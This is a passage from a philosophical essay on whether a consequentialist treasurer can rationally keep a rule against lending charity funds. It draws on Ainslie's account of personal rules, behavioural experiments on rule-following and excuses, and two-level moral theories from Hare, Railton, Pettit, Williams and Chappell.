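A further objection is that a resolution doesn't feel like one more reason to weigh. The Cookie Monster isn't supposed to weigh his resolution against the taste of the cookies. Bales and Handfield therefore adopt a version of Raz's idea and treat resolutions as second-order reasons, which can either exclude other reasons or reduce their weight. In the earlier example, Friday's loan would do £500 of good and £150 of damage to the rule. If the treasurer's resolution cut the weight of the £500 to £100, she would have more reason to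 refuse the loan than to make it.

The treasurer gets this benefit only if it is rational to keep her resolution on Friday. Bales and Handfield doubt that any simple theory could settle when keeping a resolution is rational, but their examples suggest that it isn't in her case. The Cookie Monster made his resolution to withstand a false belief he expected to have, that he could stop after one cookie, whereas the treasurer's belief that the loan is better is true. She may have made her resolution to guard against mistakes, but she isn't mistaken about the loan. Or she may have made it to win a donor's gift, but she has already received the gift.

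*The Normative Power of Resolutions* (Sun 2023) compares resolutions to promises. A woman doing yoga at six in the morning might sensibly explain that she told herself last night she would. Promises give people reasons, and nobody objects that this is bootstrapping. Sun accepts that a person who keeps a resolution after her judgement has shifted may be acting akratically, but argues that this can be more rational than following a mistaken judgement. The treasurer is right about the results of the loan, but she could still be mistaken about what she has most reason to do if her word to herself counts for more than the £350 gain. In that case, she would have a reason to keep her rule besides its results, and claim 2 would be false.

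*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests instead that a tempted person should take into account her disagreement with her own past judgement. A smoker who now thinks she should have one last cigarette can remember that she used to think otherwise, perhaps with a clearer head, and this may give her a reason to doubt her present view. The treasurer has no such disagreement, because when she adopted her rule she already accepted that it would forbid some loans that were better than leaving the money alone.

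## Personal rules, single exceptions and what experiments show

Holton's treasurer keeps her rule by never asking whether Friday's loan would be better. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people can also keep a rule after asking. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) objects that a refusal to reconsider can't explain how someone who is fully aware of a temptation reconsiders and still turns it down. He proposes that people treat their present choice as evidence of how they will choose in future, and so have more at stake than a single cigarette or drink.

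### Why people change their minds as a reward gets closer

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists usually assume that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each extra day of delay, which they call exponential discounting. Someone who discounted like this would never change her mind merely because time had passed. Ainslie argues that people and animals discount hyperbolically instead, according to the formula

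V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is what it would be worth if she could have it at once, D is the delay, and k measures her impatience. On this curve, value falls steeply over the first short delay and then more and more slowly.

Suppose a dieter gets 6 units of pleasure from a second helping, or 10 units from feeling well the next day if she refuses it. Let k be 1, with delays in days. At the table, the second helping is worth 6 and refusing it is worth 10/2, or 5, so she eats. But the day before, the helping was worth 6/2, or 3, and refusing was worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so she planned to refuse. Ainslie reports a similar reversal over years. Some people prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three, but don't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

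The dieter chooses differently if she makes a single decision that covers five evenings in a row. The table shows what each choice is worth to her as she sits down on the first evening.

| Evening | Value now of eating | Value now of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tomorrow | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| In two days | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| In three days | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| In four days | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 13.7 | 14.5 |

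Eating is worth 1 unit more tonight, but refusing is worth more on every later evening, and 0.8 units more over the five evenings together. Ainslie calls this effect *bundling*. It would not help an exponential discounter who halved the value of a reward for each day of delay. She would also value eating tonight at 6 and refusing at 5, but her five-evening totals would be 11.6 for eating and 9.7 for refusing, and adding more evenings would never reverse the order.

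Many economists prefer a simpler formula, in which people discount everything that isn't immediate by a fixed fraction and discount very little for further delay. This formula can predict bundling too. Suppose the dieter halves the value of anything she can't have tonight and otherwise ignores delay. If she decides two evenings together, eating is worth 9 and refusing is worth 10. Ainslie objects that the formula assumes people are already patient about the distant future, when their patience is part of what needs explaining.

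### How one lapse weakens a rule

If the dieter eats "just this once" tonight and refuses on the other four evenings, she gets 6 plus 9.5, or 15.5. That is more than she gets by giving in every night or by refusing every night. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, explains why a smoker who prefers the corresponding plan, to smoke today and give up tomorrow, can't count on carrying it out. Tomorrow she will have the same preferences, so she will again want to smoke that day and give up the next.

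Ainslie thinks people escape this problem by making a *personal rule* and treating each choice as a test of whether they will keep it. If the dieter eats tonight, she will expect to eat on other nights as well. Suppose she considers the next thirty evenings. By the formula, refusing on all twenty-nine later evenings is worth 7.3 units more to her now than eating on all of them, while eating tonight gains her 1 unit. She should therefore refuse if eating would lower the chance that she refuses on each later evening by more than about 14 percentage points. If she considered only five evenings, the threshold would be 56 points, so a long series gives her a much stronger motive to refuse.

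Suppose she thinks she has a 90% chance of refusing on later evenings if she refuses tonight, and a 60% chance if she eats. The difference is 30 points, so she refuses. If she lapses, she has less confidence left to protect. The next night she might put her chances at 60% if she refuses and 50% if she eats again. That 10-point difference is too small to stop her, so she eats again. Ainslie describes a recovering alcoholic in the same position. She fears that one drink would make her stop believing she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

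Confidence can also make a rule easy to keep. Ainslie cites a study of Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and say that abstaining that day takes little effort.

An exception does no damage if the person can see why it won't lead to others. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve doesn't mean she will drink during the rest of the year. Ainslie points out that she could then use the same reasoning for her birthday, a friend's birthday and Saturdays. He thinks rules survive best when there is a bright line, such as between some alcohol and none. Dieters can't draw that line with food, because they have to eat something, and they can easily exchange one diet for another. Ainslie notes that most smokers eventually quit and about half of alcoholics do, while only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight long term. This fits his theory but is weak evidence for it,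 since hunger and nicotine craving differ in many other ways.

People can also protect their confidence by misremembering. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) build an economic model of self-control in which personal rules work less well when people distort their memories of what they did or why. If a treasurer remembers Friday's loan as an advance on her own savings, she will not think of herself as someone who borrows. The lapse will then reduce her confidence only a little, so the fear of lapsing will do little to restrain her.

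If Ainslie's theory is right, the treasurer should also count how breaking the rule now would affect her later choices. In the earlier example, the loan did £500 of good and £150 of damage to the rule. If lending on Friday would also make her more likely to give in to a friend with a bad case in March, £150 may be far too low an estimate, and the loan may not be an exception case. Personal rules of Ainslie's kind therefore make true exception cases rarer, but they don't give her a reason to refuse when she has counted the damage correctly and the loan is still better.

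### Does a prediction give her a reason?

She should count the damage to the rule only if the loan causes it. In his lecture notes, Holton asks whether the two beliefs on which Ainslie's account relies are accurate: "If I hold out now, I will hold out in the future" and "If I don't hold out now, I won't hold out in the future". Bratman, in an earlier essay, *Planning and Temptation*, objected that even accurate beliefs of this kind might not give a dieter a reason to refuse. Refusing tonight might only predict that the dieter will refuse later, as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. In that case, it is unclear why the prediction should count in favour of refusing.

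Holton compares the dieter's position to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A billionaire offers you box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B holds $1,000. Last night he put $1 million in box A if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. His predictions are right 99.9% of the time, so people who take only box A can expect about $999,000, and people who take both can expect about $2,000. But the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking box A alone. Someone who refuses a second helping only because refusing is a good sign seems to be making the same choice as someone who takes only box A.

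Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, describes a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she has no reason to resist. She also has no reason to resist if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today whatever she does now, because one cigarette is harmless. Resisting seems worthwhile only if her future smoking is still undecided. Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters to her as a precedent.

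This is a persuasive description of what motivates smokers, and Ainslie says that lecture audiences agree with it. But it doesn't answer Bratman. Because of the angel, today's choice neither indicates nor influences what the smoker will do later, so the example can't show whether she cared about her choice as a sign or as an influence.

Another of Ainslie's examples is better. He imagines asking each member of a lecture audience in turn to say "cooperate" or "defect". A player who cooperates earns ten cents for everyone in the room, herself included, while one who defects gets a dollar and the others get nothing from her choice. He will stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate. It may, because they have heard her choice and will use it to guess what others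 will do. Ainslie thinks a person's successive selves are related like these players. The dieter will remember tomorrow what she did tonight, and the memory will affect her confidence and therefore what she does.

If that is right, her choice does influence her later choices, so her case differs from Newcomb's problem, where the billionaire filled the boxes before you chose. In his notes, Holton also answers the worry that people who act to send themselves a signal spoil the signal. Someone who gives money only to think of herself as generous may not be generous, but someone who refrains from smoking to think of herself as able to refrain really is refraining.

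Ainslie has a good answer for the dieter and the smoker, but it is less useful to the treasurer because her refusals don't depend on one another in the same way. A smoker gains little from one day without cigarettes if she will smoke for the rest of her life, so she needs to believe she will abstain later to have a reason to abstain today. Refusing a bad loan saves the charity £10,000 whether or not the treasurer refuses the next. She could make Friday's loan, admit that she sometimes borrows, and still have her full reason to refuse a bad loan in March, though she would need to recognise that it was bad.

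Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives an account of personal rules that doesn't depend on prediction. He returns to the example of a second glass of wine at dinner and adds to his earlier point about regret. A general policy of drinking only one glass may represent where the diner stands with more authority than her passing preference for another, because the policy organises her thought and action over time, while the preference concerns only tonight's glass. The treasurer's wish on Friday to lend is more than a passing preference, because it follows from her long-standing aim of doing good, which also led her to adopt her rule.

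Gold's solution is for an agent to ask "What should I, the person over time, do?" instead of "What should I do now?" The agent then works out the best combination of acts at different times and does her part in it, like a member of a team. This gives the smoker a reason to abstain today that doesn't depend on any forecast. But if the treasurer knows that Friday's loan is one of the eighteen good ones, the best combination of acts over her whole time in the post includes making that loan.

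### Experiments on choosing in series

Ainslie's theory predicts that people will be more patient when they decide a whole series of choices together, and also when they merely see the present choice as a sign of later ones. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both predictions in 2001. They first used an auction to find smaller sums of money that each student volunteer would take immediately rather than wait for a larger sum. The students, divided into three groups, then faced five such choices about a week apart. The first group made a new choice each week. The second made a single choice at the start that fixed all five rewards. The third also chose each week, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best guide to what they would choose in the other weeks.

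Far more students took the larger, later sums when they had to decide for all five weeks at once than when they chose week by week. The group who heard the suggestion fell in between. The pattern was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza.

Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) found a similar effect of bundling in rats. The rats chose between a smaller amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later, with the amounts set so that the rats were nearly indifferent between the two options. They picked the larger amount more often when one choice settled the next three trials than when they chose trial by trial. Rats presumably aren't taught to value patience and don't try to please experimenters, so this suggests that the effect doesn't depend on either.

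Students who choose once for five weeks can't change their minds afterwards, so they are more like Ulysses tied to the mast than a person keeping a rule. Only the group who heard the suggestion could still give in each week, so only their results bear on personal rules. Those results are also the easiest to explain another way, because telling students that a choice is revealing may hint at which choice the experimenter admires.

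A later study by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010) used a similar design with students, half of them smokers, who made four choices at two-week intervals. Smokers became more patient both when they made all four choices at once and when they heard the suggestion. Non-smokers did not, perhaps because they were already controlling themselves.

Ainslie himself describes the controlled research as "tenuous, but promising". When he asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether giving in today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He takes this to show how little people notice about their own willpower, but we would expect the same answers if many people don't treat their choices as test cases. Bulley and Schacter (2022), commenting on his work, agree that the evidence is lacking and ask for a more precise account of the mental processes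 involved.

In all of these experiments, taking the smaller sum was a choice the student would have rejected in advance. The experiments show that thinking about a series of choices can help people resist a reward they would later regret taking, but they don't show what people do when making an exception would be better.

### Obeying a pointless rule alone

A more direct test would ask people to follow a rule when they know that breaking it pays and harms nobody. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four sets of experiments that came close to this, with 14,034 people, most recruited online. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. In the instructions, they read that they would earn most by moving as fast as they could, and that the rule "is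 to wait at the stop light until it turns green." Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it affected no one else.

Of 4,970 people who only read these instructions, 70% waited. The researchers asked another 2,762 people questions beforehand to make sure they understood what waiting would cost, and 58% still waited. In a version with a grey area and a cross instead of a traffic light, 60% of 1,251 people waited. On average, participants gave up 48% of what they could have earned.

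Some participants obeyed because they thought other people would. In one experiment, participants chose whether to wait at each of five possible levels of obedience by others. 29% waited if at most a fifth of the others did, and 56% waited if more than four-fifths did. About one in five waited at every level. In a later experiment, an estimated 27% followed the rule regardless of what others did or thought. Gächter and colleagues treat the size of this group as a measure of intrinsic respect for the rule.

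Obedience did not fall overall across three rounds played alone. Among 239 people who had answered the questions about costs, 50% obeyed in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. Watching others break the rule did lower obedience. About 77% obeyed in the second round if they saw nobody else play, but only 55% did after watching six others go through the red light. People who had seen violations were also more likely to break the rule in the next round, when they were alone again. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, likewise found that examples of rule-breaking led to more of it.

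These results are good evidence that people can keep a rule even when they see that they would gain by breaking it. Many of the participants who waited had just shown that they understood what they would lose by waiting. The results don't show that waiting was rational. Participants may have supposed that the researchers had some purpose in setting the rule, or felt that following it was part of the job they were being paid for. The stakes were also small, so someone who found it slightly unpleasant to break a rule would have lost little by keeping it.

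Participants who obeyed the rule lost only their own money, but if the treasurer obeyed hers, her neighbour would lose a year. In one version of the experiment, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and obedience rose from 55% to 61%. A version in which breaking the rule *caused* a donation would be much closer to Friday's loan, and would show how many people keep a rule when obeying it does harm.

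### Using excuses

In other experiments, people could choose whether to find out if their gain came at someone else's expense. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) asked students to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for another person, and $5 for each of them. Fourteen of 19 chose the equal split. For another group, a coin toss had decided whether the other person's payments stayed the same or were swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was also better for the other person. Students could find out by clicking a button, which was free, but 44% of the 32 didn't click. For 16 students the payments had not been swapped, and only six of them chose the equal split.

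This result has held up well. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments of this type, with a total of 6,531 participants, and found that 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else. People were about 16 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could avoid the information than when they had it from the start.

Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (2011) found that seeing a better result can also give people an excuse to lie. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some rolled three times, although only the first roll counted. They tended to report the highest of their three rolls, and they lied more than people who had rolled only once. Apparently it felt less dishonest to report a six that had actually come up on a later roll.

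Other well-known findings about cheating have failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less on a set of number puzzles after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When 19 laboratories repeated the test with 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 *more* puzzles than those who recalled books they had read, a difference that chance could easily explain. A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top instead of at the bottom. Several of the same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in larger experiments published in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data in its study of car-insurance customers. So there is little evidence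 that a reminder or a signature would keep the treasurer honest.

Most people in these experiments don't take everything they could. Gächter and colleagues note that in tests of honesty people give up about 75% of what they could gain by lying. They seem to want to gain without feeling that they have done wrong, and believing "this is a real exception" would let them do that. This gives the treasurer a reason to check her finding about Friday's loan with someone else. But nobody in these experiments had a true exception and knew it, so the experiments measure how readily people accept a bad excuse, not how a good one affects them.

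### Cooperating without looking

Holton's treasurer avoids knowledge so that she can keep her rule, unlike the students who didn't click the button, who avoided it so that they could be selfish. In *Cooperate Without Looking*, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) worked out when ignorance like the treasurer's benefits the person who chooses it.

In the model, two players meet repeatedly. At each meeting, the first player receives a sealed envelope with the size of her temptation to let the second player down written inside. The temptation is usually small but occasionally large. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, and then decides whether to continue the relationship.

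Suppose cooperation gives each player 1 unit per meeting, and after each meeting there is a 90% chance of another. A lasting relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units, to each player. If the first player lets the partner down, the first player gains either 2 units (80% chance) or 20 units (20% chance), and the partner loses 10 units.

- If she looks, she will cooperate when the temptation is 2, because the relationship is worth more. She will defect when it is 20. Her partner can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2 units, from each meeting, and so does better to leave.
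- If she doesn't look, she can expect to gain 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6 units, by defecting. That is less than 10, so she cooperates, and her partner has every reason to stay.

She therefore does better by keeping the envelope closed if her partner leaves anyone who looks. If large temptations came half the time, defecting would gain her 11 units on average, and she would no longer cooperate even with the envelope closed.

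This explains precisely why donors might prefer a treasurer who says at once that the money isn't hers to lend. It is less useful for a treasurer who has already examined the loan, because a player in the model who has opened the envelope and found 20 units does better by defecting. The player's advantage came from not knowing the amount, and the treasurer loses that advantage when a neighbour arrives on Friday with the full story. The model also assumes that the partner can see whether the player looked, whereas the donors can see only that the fund is still intact.

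Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*. In their first experiment, participants decided whether to pay to help someone and could choose whether to find out the exact cost first. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both experiments, another participant then decided how much money to entrust to the person who had made this choice, and that person could return some of it or keep it all. In some pairs, the participant entrusting the money learned how the other had decided as well as what they had decided.

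People were more likely to help without looking, or without much deliberation, when others would learn how they had decided. Those who helped this way were trusted more than those who calculated first and then helped, and the trust was justified, because they returned more of the money. This gives some support to Gauthier's claim that people can judge one another's dispositions better than chance, although here the researchers supplied the evidence.

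The findings are less encouraging about secret cases. If people calculate less when someone is watching, they would calculate more in a case like the treasurer's on Friday, when nobody is. The experiments also don't show that declining to look at the cost makes people trustworthy. People who were already trustworthy may have declined to look because they cared less about the cost.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation for whole societies in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*. They argue that people adopt rules without exceptions because it can be unclear why someone has failed to cooperate. If a charity allows its treasurer to borrow for good reasons, a missing £2,000 might be a loan made for a good reason or a theft, and the trustees will have to find out which. If the charity forbids all borrowing, the missing money alone shows that she broke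 the rule. This gives the trustees a good reason to forbid Friday's loan, but it gives no reason to keep the rule to a treasurer who knows why she wants the money and will have put it back by Monday.

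## Living by rules while believing that only results matter

The treasurer believes that only results matter, but she wants to be as reliable as someone who thinks borrowing from a charity is simply wrong. Several consequentialists have tried to describe a mind that could combine that belief with that reliability.

### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare was interested in people who feel guilty about doing what they are sure is right. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, imagines returning to West Berlin with a woman hidden in his luggage. The East German police want to question her about her father, who has escaped. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, Hare lies. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty anyway, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

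Hare explains the guilt by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing, such as not lying and keeping promises. These must be simple enough to learn and general enough to fit new situations. Someone who tried to do without them would be like a driver who had to work out at every moment how to use the steering wheel and brake. At the *critical* level, people consider a case in as much detail as they like and look for a judgement they could accept from the position of everyone involved. Hare argues that critical thinking leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism.

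Like Smart, Hare thinks people are often too hurried to work out the results of each act and are liable to "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. He therefore wants intuitive principles to be firmly built into people's characters. He objects to calling them rules of thumb because an engineer feels nothing when departing from a rule of thumb, but a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels what Hare calls compunction, even if she was right to break it.

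Hare thought people should move to the critical level mainly when their principles conflict. Suppose, for example, that a man has promised his children a picnic on the river, and then an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The man's intuitive principles created the conflict, so they can't resolve it. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare also allowed critical thinking in cases so unusual that the general principles might not fit them. People also need critical thinking to choose which principles to live by.

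The treasurer's principles conflict on Friday, because she has learned both to leave other people's money alone and to help neighbours in trouble. Such conflicts are common, since almost anyone with a good reason to break a rule can find a second principle that supports breaking it. Once the treasurer thinks critically and well, she will conclude that she should make the loan. Her compunction makes the rule harder to break than the sailor's almanac was to ignore, but the rule isn't binding, because she gives it up when she knows that breaking it is better.

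### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton describes someone who might keep a commitment even when they know that breaking it would be better. He gives the example of a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to care more about the game itself. He trains himself to do so, plays better, and finds that he now enjoys tennis for its own sake. He still wants to win and doesn't hide this from himself. If his play hadn't improved, he would have given up the training.

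Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" has a similar attitude to doing good. She is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions, and she may find that calculating consequences often works badly. A timid employee who stops to consider whether to ask for a rise will lose his nerve, so he would do better to learn to ask without deliberating.

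Railton's main example is Juan, a devoted husband who says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. Railton contrasts him with John, whose wife might well be hurt to hear him say that he looks after her because people should help those they are in an especially good position to help.

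Juan's love meets what Railton calls a *counterfactual condition*. He doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible. A commitment can be strong even if it is subject to this condition. For example, most parents love both their partner and their child for their own sakes, although at most one of them can come first if their needs conflict.

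### The right character and the wrong act

Juan and Linda live apart during the week and usually see each other every other weekend. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her. Railton supposes that the fare would have done more good if Juan had sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could send the money instead, but he still goes to see Linda.

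Railton says that Juan acts wrongly but may have the best character available to him. Suppose, to invent some figures, that Juan makes ten such trips in his life, and that each does 5 units less good than the donation would have done. A man detached enough to send the money every time would do 50 units more good on those occasions. But if he also became cynical and self-centred, and did 200 units less good in the rest of his life, the devoted Juan would do 150 units more good overall, even though he would have acted wrongly ten times.

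Railton could have avoided this verdict by saying that an act is right if it comes from the best character. The philosopher Robert Adams had suggested something similar, that we should do what the most useful kind of conscience would demand. Railton rejects this idea because the most useful conscience may demand an act with worse results, and he thinks such an act is wrong. He hesitates only over rare cases in which a single better act would destroy a valuable disposition. Friday's loan is not one of them, because in an exception case breaking the rule is better even after counting the damage to the rule.

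Juan cares about Linda for her own sake, which gives him a motive for his trip. The treasurer has so far had no such motive for refusing the loan, but she could acquire one as the tennis player did, by learning to care about something for its own sake, in her case keeping faith with the donors. Refusing would then serve one of her aims. If she cared about that aim enough, claim 4, that a rational agent does what it knows best serves its aims, would no longer show that refusing was irrational. Results would still be the only justification for having the aim, which preserves most of claim 2.

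She would also have to believe that she was doing wrong, as Railton believes Juan does. If she thinks that she ought, all things considered, to do what is morally right, she is acting against her own judgement. To avoid this, she must think that people sometimes have most reason to do something morally second best. That is easy to accept about a man whose wife is unhappy, but harder to accept about someone who turns a neighbour away out of loyalty to donors who would lose nothing by the loan.

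### Benefits that disappear when the agent checks for them

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan argued in 1986 that people lose some benefits by checking whether each act will produce them. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) gives the example of a man whose friend asks for help moving apartments. If the man has to work out whether helping would do the most good overall, he isn't acting as a friend, even if he decides to help and the friend never learns that he calculated.

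Pettit explains this by what the helper would have done in other circumstances. A colleague who wants a favour may carry just as many boxes as a friend, but the friend would still have come if he had been in a bad mood or the day had been inconvenient. Pettit compares the friend to an air-conditioning system, which keeps a room at the right temperature and would still have done so if the weather had been different. Pettit counts this reliability among the consequences of the friend's act and thinks it benefits the person being helped, whether or not that person knows about it.

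If Pettit is right, the treasurer may have left something out of her calculation on Friday. A treasurer who would refuse even a safe and secret loan gives donors a reliability that they don't get from one who would make it. The £150 she estimated for damage to the rule covers only the loan's effects, such as making the next loan more tempting. Adding the value of her reliability might show that some apparent exceptions are not exceptions, but a loan that did enough good would still outweigh it. We would also have to accept that donors miss out on something when they trust a treasurer who would lend in secret, even if she never loses them any money.

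An agent who never checked the consequences might help a friend do something terrible. Pettit proposes that she let friendship guide her decisions but stay on standby, ready to take back control if a "red flag" goes up, such as a request to help move a body. She doesn't have to look for red flags each time, just as a person doesn't have to check for smoke before sitting down to dinner.

How firm this makes a rule depends on what can override it, as with Gur's disposition to comply. If only something as glaring as a dead body can override the rule, the treasurer will refuse her neighbour without calculating, which would make her very reliable. But this Friday she has already calculated, and Pettit's account of why she shouldn't have started doesn't imply that she should ignore the answer.

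### Williams on the theorist and the agent

Bernard Williams thought these two-level accounts misdescribe what it is like to have moral dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes his 1988 objection that such dispositions are also "a way of seeing the situation", not just a mechanism for producing good results. A loyal treasurer sees the £40,000 as food for people who need it, and not hers to lend, while a theorist sees her loyalty as a useful device. Williams denied that anyone can see the situation in both ways at once. He thought a consequentialist who lives by rules has to separate the theorist in herself from the self she is theorising about, and that this separation is an illusion.

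Williams (2009) makes a related charge about politics in *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Henry Sidgwick. He discusses "esoteric" morality, in which a theory governs people's conduct but can't be openly acknowledged. He called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. Under it, a few enlightened people know that only results matter, and everyone else obeys the rules they hand down. In a two-level mind, the same person hands down the rules and obeys them.

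Some philosophers think a moral theory can be true only if people can always announce it without violating it. Railton replies that this requirement would exempt one kind of act, spreading a moral theory, from being judged by its results. He adds that any way of making decisions might lead to abuse in some circumstances, however openly people taught it. His reply shows that consequentialism could be true even if people had to keep it secret, but it won't reassure anyone who dislikes the idea of a secret morality.

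The treasurer has a simpler answer, because she has nothing to hide. She can tell the donors that she never borrows, that she thinks only the good this rule does justifies it, and that by this standard some of her refusals will be wrong. If the donors believe her character is firm, they can rely on her as before.

Hare replied to the charge of a divided mind that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this for rules of thumb, which the commander follows only while they help him win. It is less clear that the comparison works for principles that cause compunction even when someone is right to break them, since a commander who wins by ignoring a principle from his training has no reason to feel bad about it.

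A better reply separates moral feelings from moral beliefs. A visitor standing on a glass floor high above a street may be frightened while certain that the glass will hold. Similarly, the treasurer may feel strongly that she mustn't touch the fund while believing that borrowing is wrong only when it has worse results. This is uncomfortable, and perhaps nobody who could do without it would choose it, but she isn't contradicting or deceiving herself. The reply assumes that moral judgements are beliefs. If they were feelings, she would be making two opposite judgements about the loan. Hare can't easily use this reply either, because he thought that moral judgements were prescriptions, and that when he lied to the guards, in a sense he thought he ought not to.

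In *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, Venkatesh (2024) finds a deeper difficulty in Williams's earlier work. Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone whose research will lead to more dangerous weapons. On Venkatesh's reading, Williams's main complaint is about how George would have to think if he were a utilitarian, rather than that utilitarians would give him the wrong advice. George would have to treat his opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among others, and consider dropping it whenever that would do more good. Williams believes that someone who thinks this way about a cause isn't committed to it.

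Consequentialists often reply that, by their own theory, it may be better for people not to believe it. Venkatesh doubts that this reply works. He suggests that utilitarians should admit that their theory favours minds without such commitments, and argue that it is right to favour them. He also points out that they can count the harm of losing a commitment that may have led someone to do good for decades. This harm could be large in George's case, since he might stop opposing the weapons once his salary depended on them. It would be much smaller for the treasurer, who can make Friday's loan and remain devoted to the charity.

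### Chappell's well-calibrated dispositions

Richard Yetter Chappell thinks consequentialists have to say what a person who really accepted their theory would be like. His *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism* (2017) argues that Railton's agent, the sophisticated utilitarian, is not that person. Suppose a demon will torture innocent people unless she comes to want other people's suffering for its own sake. She would acquire the desire, because having it would prevent a great deal of suffering, but she would then want something that her own theory says is bad.

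Chappell calls a disposition "well-calibrated" if it is worth having because of the acts it leads to. Other dispositions are worth having only for other reasons. The slave on Parfit's desert island, for example, became someone who ignores threats so that nobody would threaten him, not because ignoring an actual threat would benefit him. Chappell tentatively suggests that it is rational to act on a well-calibrated disposition.

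The treasurer's rule brings both kinds of benefit. It stops her from making the two bad loans, which is a benefit from what she does, and it gives donors confidence, which is a benefit from how they respond to her. Only the first counts towards being well-calibrated. Chappell also mentions a difficulty with his principle. A disposition can improve someone's acts overall but make them predictably worse in one small area, and he doesn't want to endorse those worse acts. If the treasurer can recognise when lending is better than refusing, those cases are such an area.

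Chappell expects that an agent could rarely know that breaking a rule would be better. Someone who wonders whether to break a promise for a small gain can break it without being sure, spend more time on the question, or keep the promise and turn to something more important. Chappell thinks they should normally keep it. But if the voice of God assured them that breaking it was better, they could break it without worrying.

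His agent therefore has what he calls rules of thumb. She avoids the division Williams complained of, because her only basic aim is to do good and her habits are ways of pursuing it. She would also make Friday's loan.

### Friendship on a condition

Railton's agent can keep a commitment when she knows that breaking it would be better, but she would give it up if her way of life stopped being defensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this readiness already spoils a friendship. Even if a consequentialist never thinks about the greater good while she is with her friend, she would end the friendship if it no longer served the greater good. In their view, the conditions on which people would end a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is.

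In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire describe Cocking and Oakley's example of an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to advance his career. He comes to care about the professor and doesn't think about his career when they are together, but he is disposed to end the friendship if it stops being useful. Baker and Maguire agree that something is wrong with this relationship, but they think something is right with it too, because he does care.

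Some conditions do a friendship no harm. Most people, for example, would end one if they found out that their friend was a serial killer. Baker and Maguire also imagine an epidemiologist, in the days before long-distance communication, who may have to go overseas indefinitely at short notice because few others can treat a certain disease. She and her friend both know this. They won't buy a house together, but they can enjoy each other's company, help each other out and be real friends. So a friendship can survive the knowledge that a serious moral demand might end it. It would be much harder to be friends with someone who was ready to leave whenever she could do slightly more good elsewhere.

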